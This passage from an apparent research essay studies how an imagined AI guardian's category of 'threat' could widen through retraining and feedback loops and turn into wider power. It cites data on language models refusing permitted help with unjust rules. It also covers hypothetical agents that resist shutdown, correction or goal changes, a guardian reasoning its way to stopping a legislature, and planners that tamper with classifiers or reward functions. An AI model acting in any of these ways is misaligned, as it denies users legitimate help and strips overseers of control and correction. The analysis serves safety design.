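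Some of the definitions changed back and forth between rounds. In the chains that used only Opus, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not merely know facts, appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds. Other definitions were stable, and nearly every version of "to forgive" included giving up resentment. Applying an early and a late version of each definition to the same reference set would be an easy way to test whether the changes have a direction. Even changes without a direction would be a problem for a guardian, because one version might allow it to close a laboratory that the next version protects.

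### Retraining on the answers people pick

Developers often put a person, or another model, between generations to choose which outputs the next model will learn from. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what this does over many rounds. In their setup, a model produces K candidate answers and a user picks one, with better-liked answers more likely to win. The next model learns only from the winners. If r(x) is the reward for answer x, which measures how much users like it, then as K becomes very large the probability p(x) of giving that answer changes as follows:

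new p(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)) / average of exp(r) over the model's current answers

Each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(reward), and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose a model calls a certain borderline incident a threat 10% of the time, and that answer earns 0.5 more reward than "harmless". Since exp(0.5) is about 1.65, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of "threat" by about 1.65. After five rounds, the odds have risen from 1:9 to about 1.35:1, and the model calls the incident a threat about 58% of the time. The users had the same mild preference for "threat" in every round, and the retraining compounded it.

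If half of each round's training data comes from the original source, in which the answer is "threat" 10% of the time, the new rate is the average of 10% and the rate that selection alone would produce. The rate climbs at first, but the original data lowers it more each round, and it settles near 19%. The last column of the table gives the results when the developers add the original data only after five rounds without it.

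| Further rounds | Selected answers only | Half original data from the start | Half original data, added after five rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 12.7% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 14.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 16.1% | 26.2% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 17.6% | 21.8% |
| Eventually | 100% | 18.8% | 18.8% |

The original data can therefore undo most of the drift even when it is added late. The rate doesn't return all the way to 10%, because users still prefer "threat".

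Selection raises the rate less when users have fewer candidates to choose from. With only two answers, five rounds raise it from 10% to about 26% instead of 58%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of its starting point if the selected answers make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates. That guarantee doesn't cover the half-and-half case with many candidates, but the calculation still leads to a single stable rate.

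The direction of the drift depends entirely on the reward. If the reward for "threat" were 0.5 lower than for "harmless", as it might be when users dislike refusals, five rounds of retraining would cut the rate of "threat" labels from 10% to about 0.9%.

Selection can also favour one category by accident. In an experiment with a model that generates small pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as planes and cats, Ferbach and colleagues kept the pictures that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever they showed. Some kinds became more common with each round, presumably because the classifier recognised them more confidently. The proportions stayed roughly even when two thirds of the training data were real pictures. Developers might similarly retrain a guardian on its most confident verdicts to avoid errors. If it tended to be more confident about threats than about harmless incidents,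 its category of threat would widen even though nobody had rewarded caution.

### People who learn from the machine

These calculations assume that the people who choose keep the same standards. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tests whether an AI's judgments can change those of the people who work with it.

Fifty people each saw 100 groups of twelve faces for half a second per group and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. On new groups, the classifier answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

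The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were unreliable. They were right only 63% of the time, so their slight tendency to say "sad" was a useful clue to their answers. To check this explanation, Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on correct answers, with 3% switched to make "sad" more common. It learned the bias of 3 percentage points without exaggerating it. They then trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", and it called every group sad. The faces gave no clue to these answers, so always saying "sad" was the best way to match them.

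This matters for a guardian because human labels are least consistent on borderline incidents. If overseers disagree about freezer failures but label them threats slightly more often than not, a model trained on their verdicts could learn that freezer failures are nearly always threats.

Next, 50 new people did the task with the biased classifier. For each group of faces they gave their own answer, then saw the classifier's and could change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of "more sad" first answers rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials with the classifier and to 61.4% in the last. When the researchers put people in the classifier's place, the bias did not grow. People who had studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group, and the people who then saw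 these answers showed no significant shift.

People were also influenced more when they believed the answers came from a machine. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the classifier but in only 11% of those with another person. When the researchers presented the classifier as a human participant, people's bias still grew, but only to 55% by the last block.

An accurate algorithm had the opposite effect in a second experiment, in which people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with it cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points increased their own overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to where people started, the two effects were about equally strong, but people believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

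Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they ran the loop only once. They didn't train a second classifier on the answers of people influenced by the first, so it is unknown whether the bias would have grown further or levelled off. They also didn't test how long the change in people lasts, and judging the mood of faces in half a second is very different from reviewing a report on a laboratory.

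The experiment casts doubt on whether it would help overseers to commit to their own verdict on each incident before they see the guardian's. The participants did this with every group of faces, but their first answers still drifted because they had learned from the classifier's earlier verdicts.

### When drift compounds, settles or reverses

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematically how a generative model and its users' preferences change each other. In each round, the model learns from the outputs that users selected, and the users' preferences then move slightly towards what it now produces. If the model trains only on these selected outputs, any output with a large enough head start eventually becomes the only one it produces. Users come to prefer that output, so the drift would not show up in their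 satisfaction.

Wei and colleagues illustrated this with a picture generator. When the simulated users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over. Both runs stayed close to an even mix when real pictures made up 90% of each round's data. The speed at which the users' preferences changed had little effect on whether one kind took over. Overseers who never changed their minds could therefore still shift a guardian's category a long way if they selected all of its training data.

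The researchers prove that the process has a single resting point, whatever the starting preferences, if the selected data makes up a small enough share of the total. Their formula for how small that share must be assumes the worst case, as they acknowledge. With the settings they used for the picture generator, it guarantees a single resting point only if the selected share is below about one part in ten billion, but in practice a share of 10% worked. The theory explains why original data helps, but developers can't use it to work out how much they need.

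Drift in a guardian would be most likely to compound if its training data were almost all its own past verdicts, whoever selected those verdicts leaned the same way in every round, and later facts rarely contradicted the verdicts. The drift would tend to settle if each round included enough data from a source the guardian had not influenced. Chains of learners also settle without such data, but where they settle depends on their priors, which perhaps nobody chose or even knows.

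To reverse the drift, developers could change what they reward, add original data or bring in a more accurate judge. Changing the reward may fail if they wait too long, because selection can make an answer more likely only if the model still sometimes gives it. If a guardian has stopped answering "file a report" to freezer failures, its overseers will never see that answer and can't select it. Developers would have to write examples of it themselves.

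Original data protects less well against someone who selects the training data maliciously. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not stop such a person from steering an image model. A laboratory's rival might steer a guardian in the same way if they could influence which verdicts went into retraining.

None of these experiments retrained a safety classifier on its own decisions, which would be a much closer test. Such a test would also need to start from carefully checked labels. If the first guardian's labels wrongly marked a new kind of weapon as harmless, mixing them into every later round would keep pushing later guardians towards the same error.

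## When a wider category is a correction and when it is an error

If a retrained guardian treats more incidents as threats than its predecessor did, the new category may be too wide, or the old one may have been too narrow. Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, describe the same ambiguity in people. They argue that how well someone tells mental illness from ordinary distress is separate from how readily they see illness, and the two are barely correlated. When most people's concepts of mental illness were too narrow, those with broader concepts may well have been more accurate, but today a broad concept may only produce more false alarms.

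### What people gained from wider concepts

A concept of bullying that covered only schoolchildren was of little use to an adult whose manager humiliated them every week. *Stop the Bullying* (Worth and Squelch, 2015) recounts how an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in 2012 that people bullied at work be able to seek a remedy individually, and how the law changed on 1 January 2014. In *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*, a profile of Haslam, McBain (2022) credits broader concepts of harm with helping to make emotional abuse and coercive control crimes.

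Haslam told McBain that it was good to recognise mistreatment that people used to tolerate, but he also worried that people might become less resilient, define themselves by their suffering and see the world as full of villains and victims.

In *Justice and the Moral Lexicon*, Niemi and Young (2016) argue that Haslam worries too much about people accused of causing harm and too little about those who suffer it. They say wider concepts give recognition to groups whose mistreatment others had ignored. They also point out that Haslam's own objections are about harm, such as when someone loses a job after being wrongly called a bully. That is true, but it doesn't answer him, because losing a job unfairly is a harm by any definition. Their better reply is that recognising a victim need not fix anyone permanently in the role of victim or offender. They cite restorative justice programmes, in which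 offenders meet the people they hurt, as having reduced both reoffending and victims' symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

Widening a category can also have practical benefits. Cikara (2016), in *Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment*, notes that people with milder conditions can get insurance to pay for treatment once those conditions count as disorders. Cikara also predicts that people who can call a subtle slight "prejudice" will feel less uncertain and be readier to object, rather than feel more helpless. The support for this prediction is indirect, since much of it comes from research on other topics, such as the effects of naming one's emotions.

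### Ordinary distress and serious harm

Critics fear that wider concepts turn ordinary distress into illness. Haslam and Tse cite a study in which American adults judged 11 conditions outside the official psychiatric manual to be mental disorders, including low self-esteem and excessive jealousy. In other research they cite, people with broad concepts were more likely to diagnose themselves than equally distressed people with narrower ones. Young adults who labelled themselves depressed also coped less well than equally depressed people who didn't, although those who cope badly may have more reason to look for a diagnosis.

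Haslam and Tse also report that people with mild anxiety or depression who used an Australian treatment programme were considerably more likely to get worse than to improve. But people with mild symptoms have little room to improve and plenty of room to get worse, with or without treatment. Haslam and Tse mention better evidence from an experiment in which researchers led people to adopt a broad concept of trauma, and those people developed more post-traumatic symptoms after an unpleasant experience.

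Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, tested what a diagnosis adds when someone's problems are borderline. They gave 261 Americans descriptions of people with borderline symptoms of depression, bipolar disorder and generalised anxiety. For some participants, each description began with a sentence giving the person's diagnosis. These are the average ratings on five-point scales:

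| Judgment about the person described | Without a diagnosis | With a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy for the person | 3.15 | 3.43 |
| Suitability for professional treatment | 3.81 | 4.13 |
| Support for special allowances at work, school and home | 3.30 | 3.44 |
| Belief that the problems will last | 2.74 | 3.11 |

The difference for special allowances could easily have been chance. The other differences were statistically significant, but they came mainly from the bipolar case, and the label did not consistently change judgments about anxiety. In a second experiment, with 684 people and three other disorders, a label again made people think treatment was more necessary.

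A label therefore seems to bring both sympathy and pessimism. However, participants could reasonably have taken a diagnosis as evidence that a professional had seen something the description left out, so these results may partly reflect trust in doctors.

The other common fear is that mild cases make serious ones look trivial. Dakin, McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*, ran five studies with 1,819 Americans. Participants learned about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment through mild examples, severe examples or both. In all five, the results supported the prediction that people given mild examples would see the harm as less serious than people given severe ones.

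If "workplace bullying" covers sarcastic emails as well as threats, the average case really is less serious, and people who reason well would rate it that way. It would be more worrying if a few mild examples changed people's view of the whole category by more than their share. Suppose people rate severe examples at 8 out of 10 and mild ones at 4. An even mixture should then get about 6, and a rating of 5 would mean the mild ones counted too much. Dakin and colleagues predicted an effect of this kind but didn't find it consistently.

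Cikara points out that people who call cerulean "blue" are no less likely to call navy "blue". Likewise, a severe case of bullying still counts as bullying when the category widens to include milder cases. But it might get less help if an official judges its urgency by the category's name alone.

### What a wider word changes

The philosopher Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, argues that both sides are wrong about what is at stake. Kitsik defines the conceptual inflation of problems as a change in how people use a term that makes it easier to indicate a problem of a certain category. People apply the term to more kinds of cases and accept it when others do the same. This definition leaves open whether the term's meaning has changed.

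Critics often say concept inflation makes communication harder. An employee who calls a company "racist" may mean that its managers are openly hostile, while the manager who gets the complaint thinks of indirect discrimination. Supporters say inflation makes communication easier, because once "sexual harassment" covered unwanted advances in the street, women could complain about them. Kitsik replies to both that people can use more words to describe what they mean. The employee can mention open hostility, and the women could have described what happened without the term.

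Kitsik responds similarly to the claim that a broad category hides differences or a narrow one hides similarities. Spanish speakers use the word "dedos" for both fingers and toes, but they can still tell them apart.

According to Kitsik, the real effect of a wider term is to change how a community distributes its attention, including money and time. This happens partly through emotion, since a report of "sexual harassment" alarms people more than a report of rude remarks. It also happens through commitment, since the head of a university may feel nothing on reading the term but still has to act because the university has publicly promised to deal with sexual harassment.

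This account explains why people's views on concept inflation follow their politics. Kitsik observes that many progressives welcome a wide use of "sexual harassment" but object to a wide use of "cancellation", while conservatives tend to favour wide uses of "censorship" and "silencing". If both sides cared mainly about clear language, they would presumably object to wide uses of all four terms.

The experiment on diagnostic labels supports part of Kitsik's account, because the label increased support for treatment. But it also suggests that Kitsik underestimates how much words affect understanding. Participants had the same description of each person's symptoms, yet one extra sentence made them more pessimistic about recovery. Perhaps people can look past a label but often don't.

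Kitsik's argument about flexible language also doesn't apply to a guardian. Listeners can adjust their response when someone calls a remark "slightly racist", but once an incident rates 7, the guardian may seal the building even if its report carefully describes the incident as minor. Commitment does apply to the guardian, in an extreme form, because the guardian's permission to act depends on what counts as a catastrophe.

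Kitsik suggests that a problem deserves priority if solving it matters for the goals a community ought to share now. Once the worst workplace harassment has become rare, people may be right to turn to subtler kinds and widen the term to match. On this view, some of the widening that follows a decline in serious harm is a reasonable choice rather than an error of perception. That seems right for a community that chooses new goals openly, but it would be a bad principle for a guardian, because each success would give it a reason to pursue lesser dangers.

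### Discovering a threat or deciding on one

Kitsik sets aside the question of what words like "racism" really cover, because nobody knows how to answer it and it is unclear why people's usage should follow the answer. That question is harder to avoid for an AI with a written mandate.

Suppose the guardian's mandate covers "deadly pathogens" and was written with smallpox and plague in mind. Years later, a laboratory engineers a particle that multiplies in the human body, spreads from person to person and kills. It has no genes and isn't descended from anything in nature. If the guardian treats it as a pathogen, has the guardian's category widened?

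The philosopher Friedrich Waismann would probably have said that the mandate left the matter open. In the 1940s he introduced the term "open texture" for the way even a careful definition can leave unforeseen cases undecided. On this view, the word "pathogen" didn't already include or exclude the particle, so someone has to decide, and deciding to include it extends the word's meaning.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that some words refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of familiar examples. People used "water" for whatever had the same nature as the liquid in lakes and rivers, so the word referred to H₂O before anyone knew any chemistry. "Pathogen" might similarly refer to whatever has the same nature as smallpox and plague. If that nature is multiplying inside a body and making it ill, the particle was a pathogen all along, and the guardian has discovered this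 without changing the word's meaning.

Smallpox and plague both multiply in the body and cause disease, but they also both have genes. If having genes is part of the underlying nature of a pathogen, the particle, which has none, isn't one. We can't tell from the examples alone which of these features matter. Threats probably have no single hidden structure comparable to a molecule's, and people group them together because of what they do.

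People can also use either theory to excuse a mistake. If a guardian began sealing laboratories over minor freezer failures, its defenders could claim that it had discovered what "threat" meant all along, or that it had reasonably settled an open case. The category's purpose is a more useful guide to whether a change is a correction.

### How to tell a correction from an error

One test is whether the new cases cause the outcome that the category was made to prevent. The engineered particle clearly passes, because it could kill millions. The original freezer failure had a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe, so it does not pass if the guardian's threshold is 1%. Designers need to write down the category's purpose before they apply this test, since nearly anything would pass if the purpose were as vague as "preventing suffering". They also need evidence about outcomes, which a guardian's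 interventions tend to hide.

Another test is whether the people who set the category accept the new cases after seeing the reasons for and against. The people who wrote the pathogen clause would almost certainly want it to cover the particle, even though they had never imagined one. But people can reject good reasons or accept bad ones, especially from a very persuasive AI. Niemi and Young recall that in the 1940s and 1950s it was normal to emphasise how victims had brought crimes on themselves. People who held that view might have rejected changes that later helped many victims, so the test is weak if it leaves out the people the category is supposed to protect.

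It also helps to ask whether the reasons for adding cases to the category would also remove some. If the particle belongs because it spreads and kills, a microbe that can do neither should be removed, even if a laboratory keeps it in a high-security freezer. A reason that can only add cases, such as "better safe than sorry", should arouse suspicion. It doesn't prove an error, though, because a category that began much too narrow may need only additions.

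The concept of domestic violence illustrates these tests. Many definitions now include emotional and financial abuse as well as physical attacks. Kunnen (2021), in *Not All Violence in Relationships is 'Domestic Violence'*, cites several that centre on power and control. One of these, from an American hotline, describes a pattern of behaviour that one partner uses to keep control over the other.

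Whether financial abuse leads to the outcome in question depends on what the category is meant to prevent. Taking away a partner's bank card belongs in a category meant to prevent physical injury only if it tends to lead to violence, but if the aim is to prevent one partner from dominating the other, it belongs whether or not violence follows. Legislators who made coercive control a crime evidently accepted the second aim. This is some evidence of acceptance after argument, though they may not have been the people who set the earlier definition.

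The strongest point in favor of this reasoning is that it removes cases as well as adding them. As Kunnen's title implies, a definition based on control excludes some violence between partners. A single shove in an argument between two people who otherwise treat each other as equals is still an assault, but it isn't part of a pattern of control. The shove is therefore excluded for the same reason that the bank card is included. Dropping the requirements that bullying be intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker can only add cases, so that change needs more support from evidence about outcomes.

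### Refusing to help people break bad rules

The same tests apply to what Pattison and colleagues call blind refusal, where language models refuse to help people get round a rule whether or not the rule is defensible. They had a model write 1,290 requests for help with breaking rules. In some, the rule was just and fairly applied. In the others, the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. In one request, the user was a journalist facing censorship by an authoritarian government.

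The requests went to 18 versions of models from seven families, and another model sorted the answers. The 75.4% refusal rate for bad rules includes every answer without usable help, even a sympathetic one that directed the user to legal channels. The models helped with 24.6% of these requests, compared with 4.2% when the rule was just, so the justice of the rule made some difference to their answers.

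Some refusals may have prevented harm. An automated check found that 57.4% of the requests about bad rules called for information that could be dangerous in itself, for example about computer security. But the models also refused 59.6% of the remaining requests. These figures imply that about a third of all the refusals involved no such danger. Those refusals do badly on the outcome test. The researchers acknowledge that the check may have flagged too many requests, so there may be more such refusals.

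A developer could reply that a model has only the user's account. Someone who wants to get around a sensible safety rule can describe it as absurd. Under the cost rule, this is a good reason for caution when a false account could lead to serious harm, but a much weaker one when the disputed rule is about the colour of a front door.

The researchers didn't ask the developers whether they would accept these refusals, so the developers' view is unknown. The researchers used an AI judge to keep only requests in which a reasonable person would immediately see that the rule didn't deserve to be followed. But a company might accept that a rule is unjust and still not want its model to help people break the law.

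The models do worst at removing cases from the category. If they refuse to help people break rules because rules protect people, the same reason should lead them to make exceptions for rules that protect nobody. The models examined whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of the cases with bad rules and 4.5% of those with just rules. But this seems to have made little difference to whether they helped. The study's figures imply that models helped in about 26% of the cases where they examined the question and 23% of those where they didn't. The real difference could be larger, because the AI judge gave models credit for examining the question more often than human reviewers did, and the figures combine models that behave very differently.

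Making a model more permissive doesn't solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests about bad rules, more than any other model, but it also helped with 33.5% of the requests about rules that were just. Five versions of GPT-5.4 helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about bad rules. Much of the difference between these models seems to come from how readily they refuse, not how well they tell good rules from bad.

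A substantial part of blind refusal therefore looks like an error, although a study that tested each model at a single point in time can't show that the category had widened. The gap between the models' reasoning and their answers would also matter in a guardian, which might correctly report that a freezer failure was harmless and seal the laboratory anyway. Overseers would need to check whether changing the facts of a case changed what the guardian did as well as what it wrote.

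## How a wider category could become wider power, and what could stop it

A chatbot with too wide a category of threat withholds help that the user can usually find elsewhere, but a guardian with the same fault would stop people from doing things. If a wider category led to more interventions, and the next version of the guardian learned to treat those interventions as normal, its power could grow a great deal without anyone voting to extend it.

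### From a category to a power

Suppose the overseers of the invented guardian label slightly too many borderline incidents as threats, and retraining on those labels raises its ratings by half a point on average. Because its mandate lets it act on anything it rates 7 or higher, the higher ratings expand its authority. If the mandate instead listed permitted actions, such as sealing a laboratory that has lost a sample of smallpox, higher ratings would produce more reports but no more closures. The same would be true if a person had to approve each closure, unless that person nearly always agreed.

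California may soon attach more power to a category of danger. Its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, uses its definition of "catastrophic risk" mainly to determine what companies must assess, publish and report. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, recommends that the state also be able to order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. This is a proposal, and officials would use the power, not an AI. If lawmakers tied shutdowns to the existing definition, a looser reading of "catastrophic risk" could let officials shut down a company's model, whereas now it would add some paperwork.

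A wider category leads to more interventions only if enough incidents lie just below the old line and the guardian has the means to deal with them. The invented guardian sees 180 incidents a year that it rates 5 or 6, so if its ratings rose by two points, its 20 interventions would become 200. If it had only enough robots to seal 20 buildings, it would have to choose among the 200, and it might neglect some serious cases without gaining any power.

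Vertical widening would make the guardian use its existing powers more often, while horizontal widening would lead it to use them in new areas of life. If the guardian came to rate a bank failure or a disputed election a 7, it could shut down the bank's network or seal the building where officials were counting votes.

The change lasts only if somebody treats the new practice as the baseline. Developers might train the next version on the guardian's recent decisions, or overseers might compare each version only with the one before. Suppose the overseers approve any update that changes the average rating of their test cases by no more than one point. Four updates that each raised every rating by half a point would all pass, and together they would take the freezer failure from 5 to 7. If the overseers had compared every version with the original ratings, they would have stopped the third update,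 which brought the total change to 1.5 points.

Human institutions can also settle into early habits. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's early choices in applying SB 53, including how officials sort reports of AI incidents, to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

### When limits on the guardian look like a threat

The guardian could also come into conflict with its overseers without any drift. In an ordinary year it stops 20 incidents that each had at least a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose a legislature votes to halve the guardian's inspections, and the guardian then misses ten of these incidents. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is then about 10%, far above the 1% at which the guardian may act. If a vote counts as an incident, the guardian could apply its rule correctly and conclude that it should stop the legislature.

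A guardian that rated only physical events, such as fires and thefts, would never rate a vote on its own powers as a threat. Horizontal widening could remove that protection. Designers would do better to add a separate rule that the guardian may never act against a decision about its own powers, however threatening it rates that decision, than to lower the rating, which may be accurate. The rule would still leave a gap, because the guardian might seal the legislature's building over a suspicious package on the morning of the vote. Such closures would need a person's approval.

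### Whether this requires an agent that plans

A wider category could lead to wider power even in a very simple machine with no plans or interest in power. For example, people could retrain an alarm that locks doors whenever a score passes 7, connect it to more doors and get used to the results.

Many worries about AI overreach concern a more sophisticated system that maximizes expected utility. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each action it could take, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability under that action and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

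*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it couldn't win games while unplugged. It would seek money and computing power to help it play better. It would also resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

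The point about checkers is a reason to expect less drift. A guardian that judged the future by its present goal would foresee that if retraining widened its category, it would send inspectors to freezer failures and have fewer left for engineered viruses, so it would have a reason to resist the retraining. But it would have the same reason to resist a correction, so if its category was already too wide when training ended, goal preservation would keep it too wide.

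The argument also depends on how the agent plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows this with an imaginary grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's reward function, the program that scores its work, mistakenly pays for rocks. A user on one square will correct the mistake if the agent passes. On other squares, the agent can change the payments itself. The best strategy differs from one design to another:

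| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| It judges the future by its present reward function and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It judges the future by its present reward function and plans as if that function would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
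| It treats the user's correction as evidence about what it ought to do | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

Only the agent that foresees and avoids the correction behaves as Omohundro predicted. Even for that agent, the proof that it would want only to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions: the function has no direct effect on the world, it carries no information about what will happen next, and the reward depends on the state of the world and not on later versions of the function. A guardian could easily violate the first assumption. If laboratories hid their accidents from a guardian with a wide category of threat, it might prevent more catastrophes by adopting a narrower one, because the laboratories would then cooperate.

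Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent is irrational only if it neglects a goal while it still has it, and an agent that has dropped a goal can no longer neglect it. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and is giving up the means to get one.

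The critic seems right about any agent that judges the future by its present goal, and designers would probably want a guardian to care about future catastrophes. But the author who replies in the discussion claims only that rationality alone doesn't commit an agent to keeping its goals, and accepts that an AI might keep them for other reasons. So it would be unwise to rely on intelligence alone to keep a guardian's category of threat from changing.

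### A goal that refers to someone else's classifier

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists three exceptional cases in which an agent might change its own utility function. The function might take up too much storage, the agent might gain from committing itself to retaliate against anyone who harmed it, or its goal might refer to the function stored inside it. Omohundro considered the last case obscure and probably not something designers would want.

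A guardian's developers could naturally choose a closely related design, in which a planner has the goal "prevent whatever the official classifier rates 7 or higher" and another team retrains the classifier every year. Anthropic already uses separate classifiers to screen dangerous requests to Claude Fable 5, and it has changed them since the launch. If retraining raised freezer failures to a 7, the wording of the planner's goal would stay the same, so the planner would have no reason to resist the change and would use all its skill to stop freezer failures.

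The exception doesn't apply if the goal specifies a particular version. A planner that has to prevent whatever version 3 of the classifier rates 7 or higher would ignore version 4's ratings and have Omohundro's reason to stop anyone from switching it to the new version.

A planner whose goal follows the latest version might also try to influence the classifier, in a direction that depends on how the goal counts incidents. If the planner loses a point for every flagged incident that gets past it, it would do best with a classifier that flagged nothing. If it gains a point for every flagged incident it stops, it would do better with 200 flagged incidents a year than with 20, so it would have a motive to widen the category. That widening would be deliberate rather than drift. Omohundro describes a similar fault in a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number on its win counter, which it can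 do without playing.

*Reward Tampering* describes a way to remove this motive. The agent pursues the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. A guardian built this way would use the classifier that its overseers would have produced if it had only ever filed reports, so it would gain nothing by influencing their actual labels. But nobody can observe the labels they would have given in that case, so someone would have to estimate them. The method also wouldn't stop the overseers' standards from changing for reasons unrelated to the guardian.

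### What drift adds to the worry

Arguments that an AI would seek power because it plans toward goals need premises that the argument from drift doesn't. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that staying switched on may help an agent achieve one of its goals without serving its goals as a whole. A guardian that wanted both to prevent catastrophes and to obey the legislature might do worse by its own standards if it resisted a shutdown. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow found formally that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that people do too, and that it takes more argument to show that an agent would permanently disempower humanity to do so.

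Even if both objections succeed, a guardian could still come to intervene ten times as often, because relabelling and retraining don't depend on its motives. A test for deception or a desire for power would not detect the problem, since the guardian might show neither.

Drift is a milder danger in another respect, because nothing would lead a drifted classifier to hide the change or resist when developers restore the old version. The worst case would probably be that the category widens unnoticed while the guardian is a simple classifier, and developers then build that classifier into a planner that protects its goals. The mistake would then be both more dangerous and harder to correct.

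No one has shown the full sequence in a single system. The experiments on students and classifiers and the simulations of lenders each covered only part of it, and none involved authority that grew with the category. Most of the comparisons between older and newer language models also show refusals falling. So the steps could plausibly follow one another in a guardian, but there is no good estimate of how likely that is.

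### How people and models differ

Some people widen concepts of harm for social and moral reasons. A classifier has no such motives, but it can learn the wider concepts from labels and text. Human concepts also change as one generation replaces another. A child learns "bullying" from how adults use the word now and never hears how their grandparents used it, so the wider meaning doesn't seem new. The same is true of a new version of a model if it learns only from recent material. But developers can keep the old version and compare how both classify the same incidents, which nobody can do with two generations of teachers.

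A model with fixed parameters doesn't learn between versions, so most changes to its category of threat would arrive in dated updates, which developers could test before release. Nobody can test a change in a human concept beforehand, because the concept shifts a little in many conversations at once.

Scale makes drift in a machine more dangerous. A thousand human inspectors would drift at different speeds and perhaps in different directions. If ten of them doubled their closures, the total would rise by about 1%, and staff at a closed laboratory could point to similar ones that other inspectors had left open. If an update changed the standard used by a single AI guardian, the new standard would apply to every laboratory that day, and there would be no other inspectors' decisions to compare it with. Developers could reverse the update just as quickly, but that wouldn't bring back research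 the laboratories had already abandoned.

### Putting a number on catastrophe

One way to keep a category from widening is to define it with numbers. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

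- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition's figures limit vertical widening, and its list limits horizontal widening. A fraud that used AI to steal $100 million and injured nobody would fall below the figures, however much it alarmed people. A laboratory accident that involved no AI model would also fall outside the definition, so a guardian with a wider job would need a different list.

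Lawmakers can change the numbers, but they have to do it openly. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gave the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gave it as more than 50. SB 53 also has a state department recommend yearly updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk". That makes the definition less likely to widen gradually through routine reviews, though it could also delay a correction.

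The definition's weakness is that it doesn't say how likely harm must be for a risk to count as "foreseeable and material". One official could set the threshold at a 1% chance and another at 0.1%. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act, which, as first proposed, covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities. If "probable" means more likely than not, this test is clearer, but a guardian following it would have to ignore a 40% chance of mass deaths.

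Suppose the guardian's mandate does give a figure, and allows it to act only if an incident has at least a 1% chance of killing more than 50 people. The guardian still has to estimate that chance. For the freezer failure to kill so many, the thawed samples would have to infect someone, the infection would have to spread outside the laboratory, and health officials would have to fail to contain it. If the guardian gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the result is:

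0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

It therefore files a report. If a retrained version gives each step a 22% chance, the result is:

0.22 × 0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%

It now seals the building. Neither the 50 deaths nor the 1% has changed, and an overseer might find each new estimate reasonable. A longer chain of steps would make the problem worse, because the errors multiply.

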